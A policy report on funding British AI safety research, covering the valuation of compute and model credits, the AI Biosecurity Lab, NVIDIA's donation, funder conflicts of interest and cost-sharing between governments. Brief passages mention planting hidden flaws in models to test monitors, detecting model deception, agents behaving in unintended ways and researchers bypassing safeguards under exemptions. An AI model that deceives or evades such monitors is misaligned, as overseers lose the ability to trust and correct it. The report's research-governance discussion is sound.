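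The change matters most to people the project had only just attracted to the field. AISI had told rejected applicants that they could revise and resubmit their proposals in a future round. An economist or physicist who spent the spring of 2026 revising a proposal then found that the round was unlikely to open that year. AISI had good reason to mention its hopes for a second round, since researchers need time to prepare, but it should have announced a date only once it and its partners had committed the money.

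## Counting compute and model access as contributions

Companies often contribute to research programmes in kind. Amazon Web Services offered the Alignment Project cloud credits, and in October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing and model access with a stated value of almost £400 million. A ministry that accepts such offers has to work out what they are worth and what happens if the supplier withdraws them.

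### What a credit buys

Safety researchers need computing because many of their experiments involve training or running models repeatedly. Suppose a team tests whether a monitoring method catches hidden flaws. It trains 20 versions of a medium-sized model, each with a different planted flaw, and each version takes two days on 64 chips. At £2 per chip-hour, this costs about £123,000, more than a quarter of the average Alignment Project award.

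A team can run experiments on any suitable computer if it uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Closed models run only on computers that the developer controls. An ordinary customer can send a closed model text and read the reply. Researchers can often show that a model misbehaves this way, but they can rarely explain why. Some studies need further access from the developer, such as a view of the model's internal calculations, permission to retrain it, a version without its safeguards, or use of the model before release.

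A credit is an allowance that researchers spend at the supplier's list price, the published price for ordinary customers. It usually has an expiry date and terms of use. Model developers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Suppose a developer charges £10 per million tokens and gives a university £50,000 of credits for one year. A team has an AI agent attempt 500 tasks 20 times each, using 200,000 tokens per attempt. The experiment uses 2 billion tokens, which cost £20,000 in credits. If the team spends the rest of the year analysing the results, the other £30,000 expires.

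The supplier also sets the price. If it replaces the model with one that costs twice as much, £50,000 of credits pays for half as many attempts. An agreement can fix the price for the life of the credits, but should let researchers benefit from price cuts, which are common in computing.

### Three values for one offer

Suppose companies offer £200 million in credits, at list price, alongside £100 million of public money. Researchers use half of the credits, and supplying those costs the companies 30 percent of list price. The companies' contribution could be counted as £200 million for the credits offered, £100 million for the credits used, or £30 million for what the companies spent supplying them.

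| Measure of the credits | Value | Match ratio (public to outside) | Total, with £100m of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of what the companies offer | £200m | 1:2 | £300m |
| List price of what researchers use | £100m | 1:1 | £200m |
| Cost to the companies | £30m | 3.3:1 | £130m |

A minister could therefore claim that each public pound attracted £2 (the list price of what companies offered), £1 (the list price of what researchers used) or 30p (the cost to the companies). The £2 figure is only an upper limit on what researchers might receive. The £1 figure is a better guide to the resources that reached the research, and the 30p figure measures what the companies gave up.

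The choice matters even more when it determines how much public money is released. Under an uncapped 1:1 match, the same credits would release £200 million of public money if officials counted the offer, and £30 million if they counted the cost. In the first case, the companies would have directed £200 million of public spending at an eventual cost of £30 million.

The 30 percent is an assumption, and the true figure depends partly on how busy the supplier's computers are. Donating time on computers that would otherwise sit idle costs the supplier little more than electricity. When the computers are fully booked, each donated hour is one the supplier could have sold, and the cost approaches list price. A company may refuse to disclose its costs to a ministry, but an independent accountant could certify them in confidence.

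None of the three figures measures what the credits are worth to the recipients. Suppose a laboratory gets £10 million of credits, but with £10 million in cash it would have spent £4 million on models and £6 million on biologists. The credits save it £4 million. The other £6 million pays for extra model use that the laboratory wanted less than the biologists. Access to an unreleased model may be worth more than any number of credits, but it has no list price, so officials do better to describe it than to invent a figure.

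A reasonable rule for matching is to count credits only once researchers have used them, at the price a large customer would have negotiated, and only up to the amount in each project's approved budget. If large customers get 20 percent off, the £100 million of used credits counts as at most £80 million. The rule also gives companies a reason to make their credits easy to use.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

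On 24 October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will cover threats that advances in AI make possible, but it is not an alignment laboratory. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at "up to £300mn" by adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's contributions to the £100 million of public money. Two other companies will make contributions of unstated value.

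| Company | What it will provide, according to the Cabinet Office | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compute and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme | £100m |
| Anthropic | Model credits, trusted model access and dedicated technical support | Up to £100m |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to provide" access to its Gemini and specialised science models | None |
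| Basecamp Research, a British AI life-sciences company | Access to its AI-biology models, and technical expertise | None |

OpenAI's offer is a fixed sum and includes computing, which the lab could perhaps use to train its own models. Anthropic's offer is a maximum, and it is unclear whether staff time and model access count towards the £100 million. HM Treasury described the whole £200 million as model credits, which leaves out the computing and the technical support.

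Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. The offer has the same proportions as the worked example, so if the lab used half of the credits and those credits cost the companies 30 percent of list price, the £300 million would amount to £200 million of resources used, or £130 million at cost. Actual use could be much higher or lower.

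A rough staffing estimate suggests the lab may struggle to use all its credits. The government has not said how long its £100 million has to last, but over five years it would come to £20 million a year, alongside £40 million a year of credits. If the lab spent all its public money on staff at £150,000 each a year, it could employ about 133 people, and each would have to use £300,000 of credits a year to use them up. A scientist who runs many AI agents at once could do that, but a biologist at a laboratory bench probably could not. The lab would get more from the credits if it could share them with universities and public partners such as the UK Health Security Agency, but the government has not said whether it can.

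The government has also not published an expiry date, the prices that apply, or the grounds on which either company could withdraw. It should publish these terms, particularly because it has close ties with its suppliers. Reid (2026) reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and welcomed the lab on the company's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. His move is not evidence of favourable treatment, but published terms would let outsiders check for it.

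The government's total for the lab combines public money with credits at face value, but its total for the wider AI package, announced the same day, includes only public money. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* put the package at around £600 million, and the public items in it add up to about £621 million without the credits.

The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money to the lab. A foundation deciding whether to give should start from the £100 million in cash, since credits cannot pay for salaries, laboratory space or clinical samples. A cash donation could be especially useful if the lab has more credits than its staff can use.

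### NVIDIA's $250 million of computing

Ten days earlier, NVIDIA had announced a donation of computing, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At the late-October exchange rate, this is about £187 million in total, or £37 million a year. The annual amount is more than 60 percent of AISI's planned annual budget before the latest increase. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* noted that the pledge followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and others that AI agents had behaved in unintended ways.

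Most of the computing will go to the wider British research community. An unspecified proportion will support the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by the University of Oxford; the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London; and Imperial College London. NVIDIA will pay for access to computers in the UK through its British cloud partners.

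NVIDIA has not named anyone to allocate the computing, and it has yet to agree on the providers, the technical design and the commercial terms. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the donation in NVIDIA's announcement but did not describe a role for the government in distributing it.

Whoever allocates the computing will have to decide what counts as safety research. BOLD develops AI systems that keep learning and adapting, and SOFAIR explores new open-source designs for AI. NVIDIA says it will dedicate the computing to safety and security, but a laboratory that builds new kinds of AI can describe much of its ordinary work as safety or security research. An independent panel run by AISI or UKRI could apply a published definition, with NVIDIA advising on technical matters but not voting.

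The amount of compute donated depends on the price per chip-hour, which NVIDIA has not given. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $50 million would keep about 1,900 chips running all year. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has about 5,000 NVIDIA chips, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week*. The donation would therefore add substantially to the compute that academic safety researchers can use, but it would be less than 2 percent of the 120,000 chips that NVIDIA (2025) said it and its partners would install in Britain.

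NVIDIA's actual cost is harder to estimate than a model developer's because NVIDIA is buying the computing from its cloud partners. If it pays them the full $250 million, the donation starts out close to a cash gift. But those partners buy their chips from NVIDIA. If they spent 40 percent of the money on extra chips, and NVIDIA kept 70 percent of that as profit, it would recover $70 million, leaving a net cost of $180 million.

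The cost could also be much lower. AIwire (2025) reported that NVIDIA had agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, an American cloud company with data centres in Britain, fails to sell before the contract ends in 2032. If some of the donated hours came from such an arrangement, donating them would cost NVIDIA almost nothing, because it would have paid for them anyway. NVIDIA has not said that CoreWeave will take part, so this possibility is only a reason to ask where the hours would come from.

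EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that researchers will receive computing capacity instead of grant payments, so they will need money from elsewhere to use it. Even if computing took up half of a typical project's budget, using £37 million of computing a year would require another £37 million a year for salaries and other costs, which is more than the entire first round of the Alignment Project. A government could therefore add a lot of research by funding the people who would use the computing. Without such grants, the computing would go mainly to groups that already have staff, and some of it might go unused.

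The donation does not include access to closed models either. A team could use the chips to train its own systems or study open-weight ones, but it would still need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to examine their models.

### Keeping control of the research

**Dependence on one supplier.** Suppose the AI Biosecurity Lab builds its detection tools around GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-sciences research. When the credits run out, the lab has to pay the list price or rebuild the tools. If it was using £20 million of credits a year, the list-price bill would equal its whole annual public budget in the five-year example. The government could negotiate a price ceiling for the two years after the credits expire and require the lab to make every essential tool work with at least one other supplier's model. With both OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, the lab can build its tools this way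 from the start.

Publicly owned computing reduces the dependence but does not end it. A university that owns a supercomputer decides who uses it, and a supplier cannot easily take back chips it has already sold. But Isambard-AI runs on NVIDIA hardware, so NVIDIA would have a strong position when the university replaced that hardware. Britain also takes part in EuroHPC, a European programme of shared supercomputers. In February 2025 the government committed £7.8 million to help British researchers and businesses participate, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK-backed AI companies to transform British cancer care*. That is about a fifth of one year's worth of NVIDIA's donation.

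In the Treasury's announcement of the AI package, Narayan argued that Britain should not rely entirely on technology built overseas. In the same announcement, the government promised a lab that relies heavily on models from two American companies. The package also includes £18 million for training in chip design, but this will not give British researchers a domestic alternative for many years, if ever.

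**Losing access after unwelcome findings.** Suppose the lab finds that a developer's model gives far more help to someone making a pathogen than the developer had claimed. The developer could close the lab's account or, less visibly, let the credits lapse or give the lab the next model six months late. The lab could lose years of work, while the developer would lose little. CNA put Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, so Anthropic's entire contribution to the lab, even at list price, is at most about 1 percent of one year's expenses.

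The agreement can make retaliation harder by guaranteeing the lab access for a fixed period and promising it new models at the same time as other trusted partners get them. It can limit suspension to listed causes, such as a security breach, and require the company to give the ministry its reasons in writing. A company may be unable to explain a justified suspension publicly without revealing a weakness, so a reviewer with security clearance, acceptable to both sides, could examine such cases.

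At present the company has most of the discretion over access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme in which OpenAI vets developers and sponsors their access to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI also gives access to selected American and allied government bodies with approved missions, and expects to keep changing the arrangements as it learns from the first users. This is sensible for a model that could be dangerous if misused. But a public laboratory cannot plan five years of research around permission that may change, so the government should ask for a standing approval that covers the laboratory's whole programme.

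A cash reserve would let the lab buy ordinary commercial access if a partnership broke down, but only a law could force the developer to restore access to unreleased models.

**Limits on testing and publication.** Commercial terms for AI models commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, and automated monitoring may suspend an account that asks for dangerous biological information. Safety researchers may need to do both, so they need a written exemption that lists the permitted tests and a named contact at the company who can restore a blocked account within a day or so. The company could have up to 30 days to review the research for dangerous details, but no right to stop publication or edit the conclusions.

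OpenAI designed Rosalind Biodefense to help people build defences, including systems for early detection and for screening DNA orders. It has not said whether participants may publish weaknesses they find in the model itself. A team that mainly wants to study such weaknesses should settle this with OpenAI before accepting access. It could study some questions with an open-weight model on a public computer, where no supplier can refuse permission, although the results may not apply to the strongest closed models.

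**Credits can bias research towards the donor's products.** They make one company's models free while its competitors' models still cost money. Suppose a team plans to compare five developers' models at £20,000 each and has credits from two of them. It needs £60,000 in cash to test the other three. Without that money, it will test only two and publish a narrower study, even though nobody told it to. A ministry can prevent this cheaply by setting aside money for comparisons. If 20 teams a year each needed £60,000, the fund would cost £1.2 million a year.

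Donated computing distorts research less than model credits do, because researchers can run any open-weight model on it. But NVIDIA's programme includes research that uses two of its own products, the OpenShell software for running agents securely and a reference design called Sentry. This research could be valuable if many companies adopt the products, though NVIDIA would have good commercial reasons to pay for it anyway. The allocation rules should therefore let researchers choose other software and give no extra points to proposals that use NVIDIA's.

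## Taking money from the companies whose systems are studied

AISI tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies back the Alignment Project, which AISI runs. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, back it too. OpenAI's grant pays for outside research, not for AISI's testing. AISI still has a conflict of interest, because it has to look for faults in a company's products while hoping that the company will keep contributing.

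### Four routes of influence

Suppose a developer gives £5 million to a public research fund. The developer can influence the choice of topics by offering the money only for mathematical theory, which is unlikely to expose flaws in any particular product. It can influence the choice of grantees if one of its employees scores the proposals and marks down a known critic. It can control which results are published, and when, if the grant agreement lets it delay or edit a paper. Officials who hope for another £5 million next year may also play down an awkward finding without being asked.

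Written rules can protect the choice of topics, the selection of projects and the right to publish, but they can't stop officials from being tactful, without leaving any record of it, toward the companies that contribute money.

AISI depends on these companies more for access than for money. OpenAI's £5.6 million equals about 8 percent of AISI's planned budget for 2025/26, and it funds research outside AISI. But AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

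AISI lost some of this access in September 2026. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without letting AISI test it first, which it had not done before, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received access. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October, the AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

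These reports describe American policy rather than retaliation for an unwelcome finding. They also suggest that a company's funding is only loosely connected to the access it gives AISI. Anthropic withheld a model despite backing the Alignment Project, and Google supplied one although it is not listed as a backer. If AISI refused company money, it would still need access to the companies' models, which is its main reason for tact.

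### Evidence from medicine, food and tobacco

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship, because it has thousands of trials on similar questions with declared funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results 27 percent more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

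The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. But a sponsor can get a favourable answer from a well-run trial by choosing a convenient comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. An AI developer could similarly compare its new safeguard with no safeguard instead of a competitor's. Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to work.

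Mixed funding is closer than industry funding alone to what a government would arrange. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those that also had other funders. The other funders may have made the trials more neutral, or may have joined trials whose outcome was less certain. Openness about methods made no detectable difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90 percent of trials with a public protocol and 84 percent of those without one, a gap that chance could explain.

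The pattern in food research is similar. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. Among the studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 with only industry money reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

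Sponsored studies sometimes report less favourable results than independent ones, but may still draw more favourable conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without industry money found larger benefits. However, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Reviewers of sponsored AI research should therefore check both that the data are sound and that the conclusions follow from them.

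The evidence on how sponsors influence the choice of topics is thinner but probably more relevant to a general research fund. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also reports a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by food companies. About 40 percent of the projects dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and only 10 percent with highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies were correct, the public would still learn too little about the sponsors' products.

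*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found that links with industry pulled university research towards companies' needs, while others found no significant effect. Most of these studies relied on case studies, interviews or surveys, and scientists may not notice what has shaped their own choices.

Outsiders often cannot see the influence either. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* used internal tobacco company documents to examine how the industry had shaped a study of second-hand smoke. Few industries have had to publish millions of pages of their correspondence, so this kind of check is impossible for most sponsors. The paper recommends that journals require authors to disclose what a sponsor did during the research and writing, as well as what it paid.

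These findings apply most directly to AI evaluations, in which a product can pass or fail. They apply less well to much of the Alignment Project. Economists who model how an AI system might respond to incentives are not judging whether one company's model is safer than another's, so the main risk there is that industry money could skew the choice of topics.

### Company money in AI research

Studies of AI research mostly count researchers' ties to companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could determine had taken money from large technology companies. The sample covers only a few rich institutions, and a professor who once held a company fellowship may have remained completely independent.

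*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) examined what researchers value, using 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Ties to technology companies grew sharply between the two periods. Only 15 percent of the papers connected their work to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. But the study cannot show that company money caused this neglect, because mathematicians without sponsors also tend to leave out social consequences.

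Unlike the medical reviews of drugs, neither study compared the findings of company-funded and independent tests of the same model. Such a comparison would be hard because AI evaluations use different tasks and scoring rules, and models change within months. A public fund could make it easier by requiring every grantee to register tests in advance and declare any money, credits or special access from the developer.

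Job prospects also tie researchers to these companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70 percent of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A doctoral student who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to avoid offending it even if a government ministry pays for the whole project.

### The Health Effects Institute

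The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, is a long-running precedent for joint funding by a government and the industry under study. It opened in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry agreed to split its core costs equally. Car makers had a legal reason to take part, because the Clean Air Act prohibited emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health.

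HEI separates the people who commission research from those who judge it. A research committee of independent scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A review committee, whose members took no part in choosing the studies, assesses each final report and writes a commentary that HEI publishes with the report. HEI publishes results whichever sponsor they favour, and does not recommend policies.

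HEI's best-known test involved the Harvard Six Cities study. Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after adjusting for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this work when it proposed stricter limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

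Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. HEI chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the data. The team first checked the data against the original records and repeated the calculation, which gave 28 percent instead of 26. It then tried other statistical models and added variables that might have explained the difference between the cities. The link between pollution and deaths remained, although it was stronger among people with less education. HEI published the reanalysis in 2000, confirming a finding that was expensive for the companies that paid for half of its core budget.

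One famous case cannot show how HEI's sponsors affected its ordinary work, and people remember this one partly because the result went against industry. The balance between the sponsors also mattered, because the EPA and the car makers wanted different answers and each had a reason to watch the other. AISI is not a regulator, and a British minister who wants AI investment may hope for much the same results as the companies. AISI also needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas HEI's researchers could measure the air without a car maker's permission.

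An equal split has its own weakness, because the EPA's half depends on Congress and the administration in office. If the government's payments stop, the institute has to shrink or rely mainly on industry, which would end the balance that made its findings credible. An AI version would need a rule that cuts the companies' contributions when public funding falls, or a reserve large enough to finish studies under way.

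The review committee would be easier to copy than the funding. The Alignment Project's own staff check its grantees' final reports. Paying outside reviewers £5,000 a report to assess all 60 and publish a short commentary on each would cost £300,000, about 1 percent of the first round's £27 million.

### Safeguards in the Alignment Project

OpenAI's assurance that its grant does not influence selection is credible for the first round, because OpenAI joined late. But the assurance describes existing procedures and does not bind OpenAI or AISI in later rounds.

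OpenAI also said that it concentrates on alignment work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, and that it wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, including ones that would matter if today's methods stopped working. This division of labour is a sensible way to use scarce access, but it would leave the closest study of OpenAI's models to OpenAI. AISI had set the project's research priorities before OpenAI contributed, so the emphasis on theory is not evidence of the company's influence. A government that relied on such gifts for years should still check how many of its grantees examine real products.

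The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described the project's panel as independent of the research sponsors who helped applicants, but did not say that it was independent of the funders. Each funder could also apply its own criteria, so a company could reject a proposal for threatening its interests. AISI could limit this by publishing which funder paid for each project and keeping enough public money to fund highly ranked proposals that companies reject.

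AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest, but its guidance does not specify who must declare a conflict, who judges it, or when a reviewer must be recused, meaning they take no part in the decision. DSIT's example grant agreement requires grantees to keep procedures for managing actual or perceived conflicts of interest, but this clause does not apply to funders or advisers.

Two advisers have ties to a grant recipient or a funder. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported when the project began. OpenAI announced its contribution about seven months later. Kolter also chairs the committee that oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

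Neither role shows that anything improper happened. The AI Security Institute says that the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and its award announcement says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed full proposals. Neither page says that advisers chose grantees. The announcement names Bengio as LawZero's founder but does not mention his advisory role or any recusal.

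The government's disclosure was incomplete. When DSIT announced OpenAI's money, it listed Kolter only as a Carnegie Mellon professor and Bengio only by his academic posts in Montreal. Both men's other roles were already public, so DSIT could easily have included them. Schmidt Sciences, a backer of the project, did disclose in its own announcement that Kolter was one of its grantees and that it had supported Bengio's research.

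Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. Another of the project's advisers is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and describes him as a senior adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Excluding everyone with a connection would remove many of the people best able to judge the work.

Advisers also have strong opinions about which research matters, but these should be handled differently from financial interests. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that everyone brings beliefs and experience to research, while sponsorship systematically amplifies the sponsor's interests. By this reasoning, a fund should balance an adviser who favours mathematical proofs with colleagues who disagree, and have a recusal rule for advisers who sit on a contributor's board.

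A workable rule would require reviewers and advisers to declare jobs, board seats, shares and research funding from the past three years. They would leave the discussion of any proposal from their own organisation, a recent collaborator or a competitor. A company director would also stay out of decisions about research on that company's products. AISI would publish the declarations and record each recusal. If a reviewer had ties to a tenth of the 101 shortlisted teams, colleagues would have to cover about ten proposals. That extra work would be worthwhile because AISI could then answer a question about LawZero briefly.

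### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unearmarked gifts | A donor choosing topics or grantees | Officials hoping for the next gift | Some donors give less or nothing |
| Cap on each donor's share | Dependence on one company | Dependence on companies as a group | The fund turns money away |
| Compulsory levy | Companies choosing whether and how much to give | Lobbying over the rate; dependence on model access | New law and several years' delay |
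| Foundation money only | Direct payments from developers | Donors' shares in AI companies | Fewer contributors |
| No company money | Financial dependence on companies | Dependence on model access | Taxpayers replace the money or research shrinks |

A company can make an unearmarked gift by paying several years' money in advance, with no right to choose projects or recover unspent money. This removes much of its power over the fund during those years, though officials may again become wary of offending the company as renewal approaches. The arrangement costs the public little and should be the minimum condition for any gift.

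Capping each donor's share can shrink a fund. OpenAI supplied about 21 percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Under a 10 percent cap on each donor, if the others had still given £21.4 million, OpenAI could have given only about £2.4 million. The fund would have lost £3.2 million, or about seven grants of average size. Such a cap also does little if several companies share an interest, since four developers could together supply 40 percent of the money. A government should therefore also cap their combined share. A gift of the same size creates more dependence in a smaller body. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the annual budget of AISI's American equivalent at $10 million, so a gift as large as OpenAI's would equal three quarters of it.

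British gambling companies used to decide how much to give to research and treatment for gambling harm, and some gave very little. In April 2025 the government replaced these donations with a levy of between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what operators keep after paying out winnings. The levy is compulsory, so operators can't withhold payment because they dislike a study. A fifth of the money goes to research through UKRI, which also backs the Alignment Project.

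An AI levy could work in the same way. If developers had combined British sales of £5 billion, a 0.5 percent charge would raise £25 million a year, nearly as much as the first round of the Alignment Project. But Parliament would have to decide which companies must pay, and the Treasury would have to agree to reserve the money for research. Ministers took about 20 years to impose the gambling levy after Parliament gave them the power to do so. The US government has objected to Britain's digital services tax, which falls mainly on American technology companies, and would probably object to this levy too. That matters to the institute because the White House has already interrupted its access to American models.

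A rule that allows only foundation money would exclude OpenAI but perhaps not the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company. Donors to other foundations also hold AI shares. A donor's legal form reveals little about its financial interest, so the rule needs a test of that interest, such as whether AI companies make up more than a set share of the foundation's assets.

If AISI had refused OpenAI's grant, it would have needed £5.6 million from elsewhere to avoid cutting projects. That is less than 5 percent of the extra £120 million the Treasury announced for AISI in October 2026. The government can evidently afford to replace gifts of this size if it thinks independence is worth the money. Access to unreleased models is harder to buy, so the government may still need in-kind help from the companies.

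A government could also have separate bodies raise the money and test the models. UKRI could collect the companies' money and run the grants, while AISI only tested models and advised on research priorities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because grant-making would stretch its technical staff. AISI would also not have to seek donations from the companies whose models it tests. However, applicants might lose some of the help that AISI's experts gave them, and UKRI would need to recruit reviewers who know the field.

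### Whether companies should pay

Critics worry about the appearance of bias as well as bias itself. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that the project's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about its independence, and that some researchers doubted voluntary coalitions could keep pace with the technology. If a fund takes OpenAI's money, the public may discount its favourable findings about OpenAI, even if the research is sound.

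One argument for taking company money is that developers create the risks and expect to earn the profits, so it seems unfair for taxpayers to pay for all safety research. Company money can also support outside researchers, whose mistakes may differ from the companies' own. If a government refused all such money on principle, some good proposals would go unfunded and the companies would keep the money.

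The fairness argument is sound, but it is a better argument for a levy than for gifts. If companies owe the public this research, they should not decide how much to pay and when to stop. Until a levy exists, a government can reasonably accept capped, unearmarked gifts for general alignment research, where a biased result would rarely help one company directly. It should use only public money to evaluate named companies' models, because the medical evidence applies most closely to those evaluations and the sums are small enough for a treasury to cover.

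## Sharing the cost with other governments

Another government can contribute to a research fund without having an AI company's commercial interest in the results, but it usually wants its money to go to its own researchers.

### Why states share costs, and why they hold back

Safety findings are useful outside the country that pays for them. If a Canadian team publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, British officials can use it the next day for free. States therefore have good reason to share the cost, but each may also be tempted to let others pay.

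Suppose a £1 million project would produce findings worth £600,000 to each of three states, A, B and C. The findings would be worth £1.8 million in total, but no state would fund the project alone. If the three split the cost equally, each would gain about £267,000. If A and B paid £500,000 each, they would still gain £100,000 each, and C would get its £600,000 without paying, which economists call free-riding. Every state would like to be in C's position, and if they all wait for the others to pay, nobody funds the project.

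States get extra benefits from research done at home, because it pays local salaries and trains people whom a ministry can later hire or consult. If a £1 million project is worth £600,000 to a state wherever it takes place, and hosting it is worth another £500,000, the host gets £1.1 million of benefit and would pay the whole cost. It would refuse to pay £1 million for an identical project abroad, which would bring it only £600,000 of benefit.

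"Fair return" is the demand that a state's researchers receive about as much as the state pays in. Officials can measure it by dividing a country's share of the grants by its share of the contributions. A country that pays a third of the budget and receives a ninth of the grants has a return of 0.33. The European Space Agency applies a version of this principle to its industrial contracts. The measure is easy to explain to a parliament, but it counts only where the money is spent, not the findings that every member can use.

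### Three kinds of common pot

The European Union faced this problem from 2002 to 2020 with ERA-NET, a set of schemes under its research programmes in which national research agencies ran joint calls for proposals. Participating agencies could choose between three ways of paying for the winning projects.

A **real common pot** funds the best proposals wherever the researchers work. In a **virtual common pot**, agencies coordinate, but each pays only its own country's researchers. A **mixed common pot** keeps most of the money national and puts the rest into a shared reserve for good proposals that national budgets cannot cover. The reserve often came from the EU, which in the last version of the scheme paid up to a third of a joint call's cost.

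Evaluations for the European Commission found that agencies used the virtual pot most, because they could join without changing national law or persuading a finance ministry to pay foreign researchers. Its main weakness was that highly ranked proposals went unfunded when one country's money ran out. The problem was worse because ERA-NET projects usually combined teams from several countries. If three teams each need £300,000 and one agency has nothing left, the project can fail even though the other two agencies have £600,000 between them to fund it.

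Real pots let agencies fund proposals in ranked order, but few agencies could or would use them, because of legal limits on paying foreigners and the demand for fair return. Mixed pots funded some proposals that a virtual pot would have lost, though the agencies had to agree in advance on how to use the reserve. The evaluations drew heavily on surveys and interviews with the agencies, so they are better evidence of what agencies will accept than of which pot produces the best research.

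### How a ranking loses two good projects

Suppose governments A, B and C each have £3 million and pay only their own researchers. Every project costs £1 million. A joint panel ranks the proposals, and the best nine are five from A, three from B and one from C.

Suppose governments A, B and C each have £3 million for safety research, and each project costs £1 million. A's researchers propose five good projects, B's propose three and C's propose one. If each government funds only its own researchers, A can afford three of its five projects, B funds all three and C funds its one. C's other £2 million lapses or goes to weaker proposals from its own researchers. If the governments pooled their £9 million, they could fund all nine projects instead of seven.

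C has an understandable reason to refuse a single account. Its remaining £2 million would fund two of A's projects. If each project's findings are worth £600,000 to each state, as before, C would get findings worth £1.2 million and lose £800,000, while the three states together would gain at least £1.6 million. A could compensate C, for example by paying more into the next call, but it would have to promise this before anyone saw the ranking.

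A £2 million reserve from an outside funder solves the problem without asking C to pay A's researchers. It adds less than a fifth to the £11 million now available and funds A's fourth and fifth projects, while the other seven go ahead as before. A reserve taken from the states' existing budgets is less effective. If each state contributes £1 million, A and B can then pay for only two projects each themselves. Two thirds of the reserve goes to projects they could have funded anyway, so the total rises only from seven to eight.

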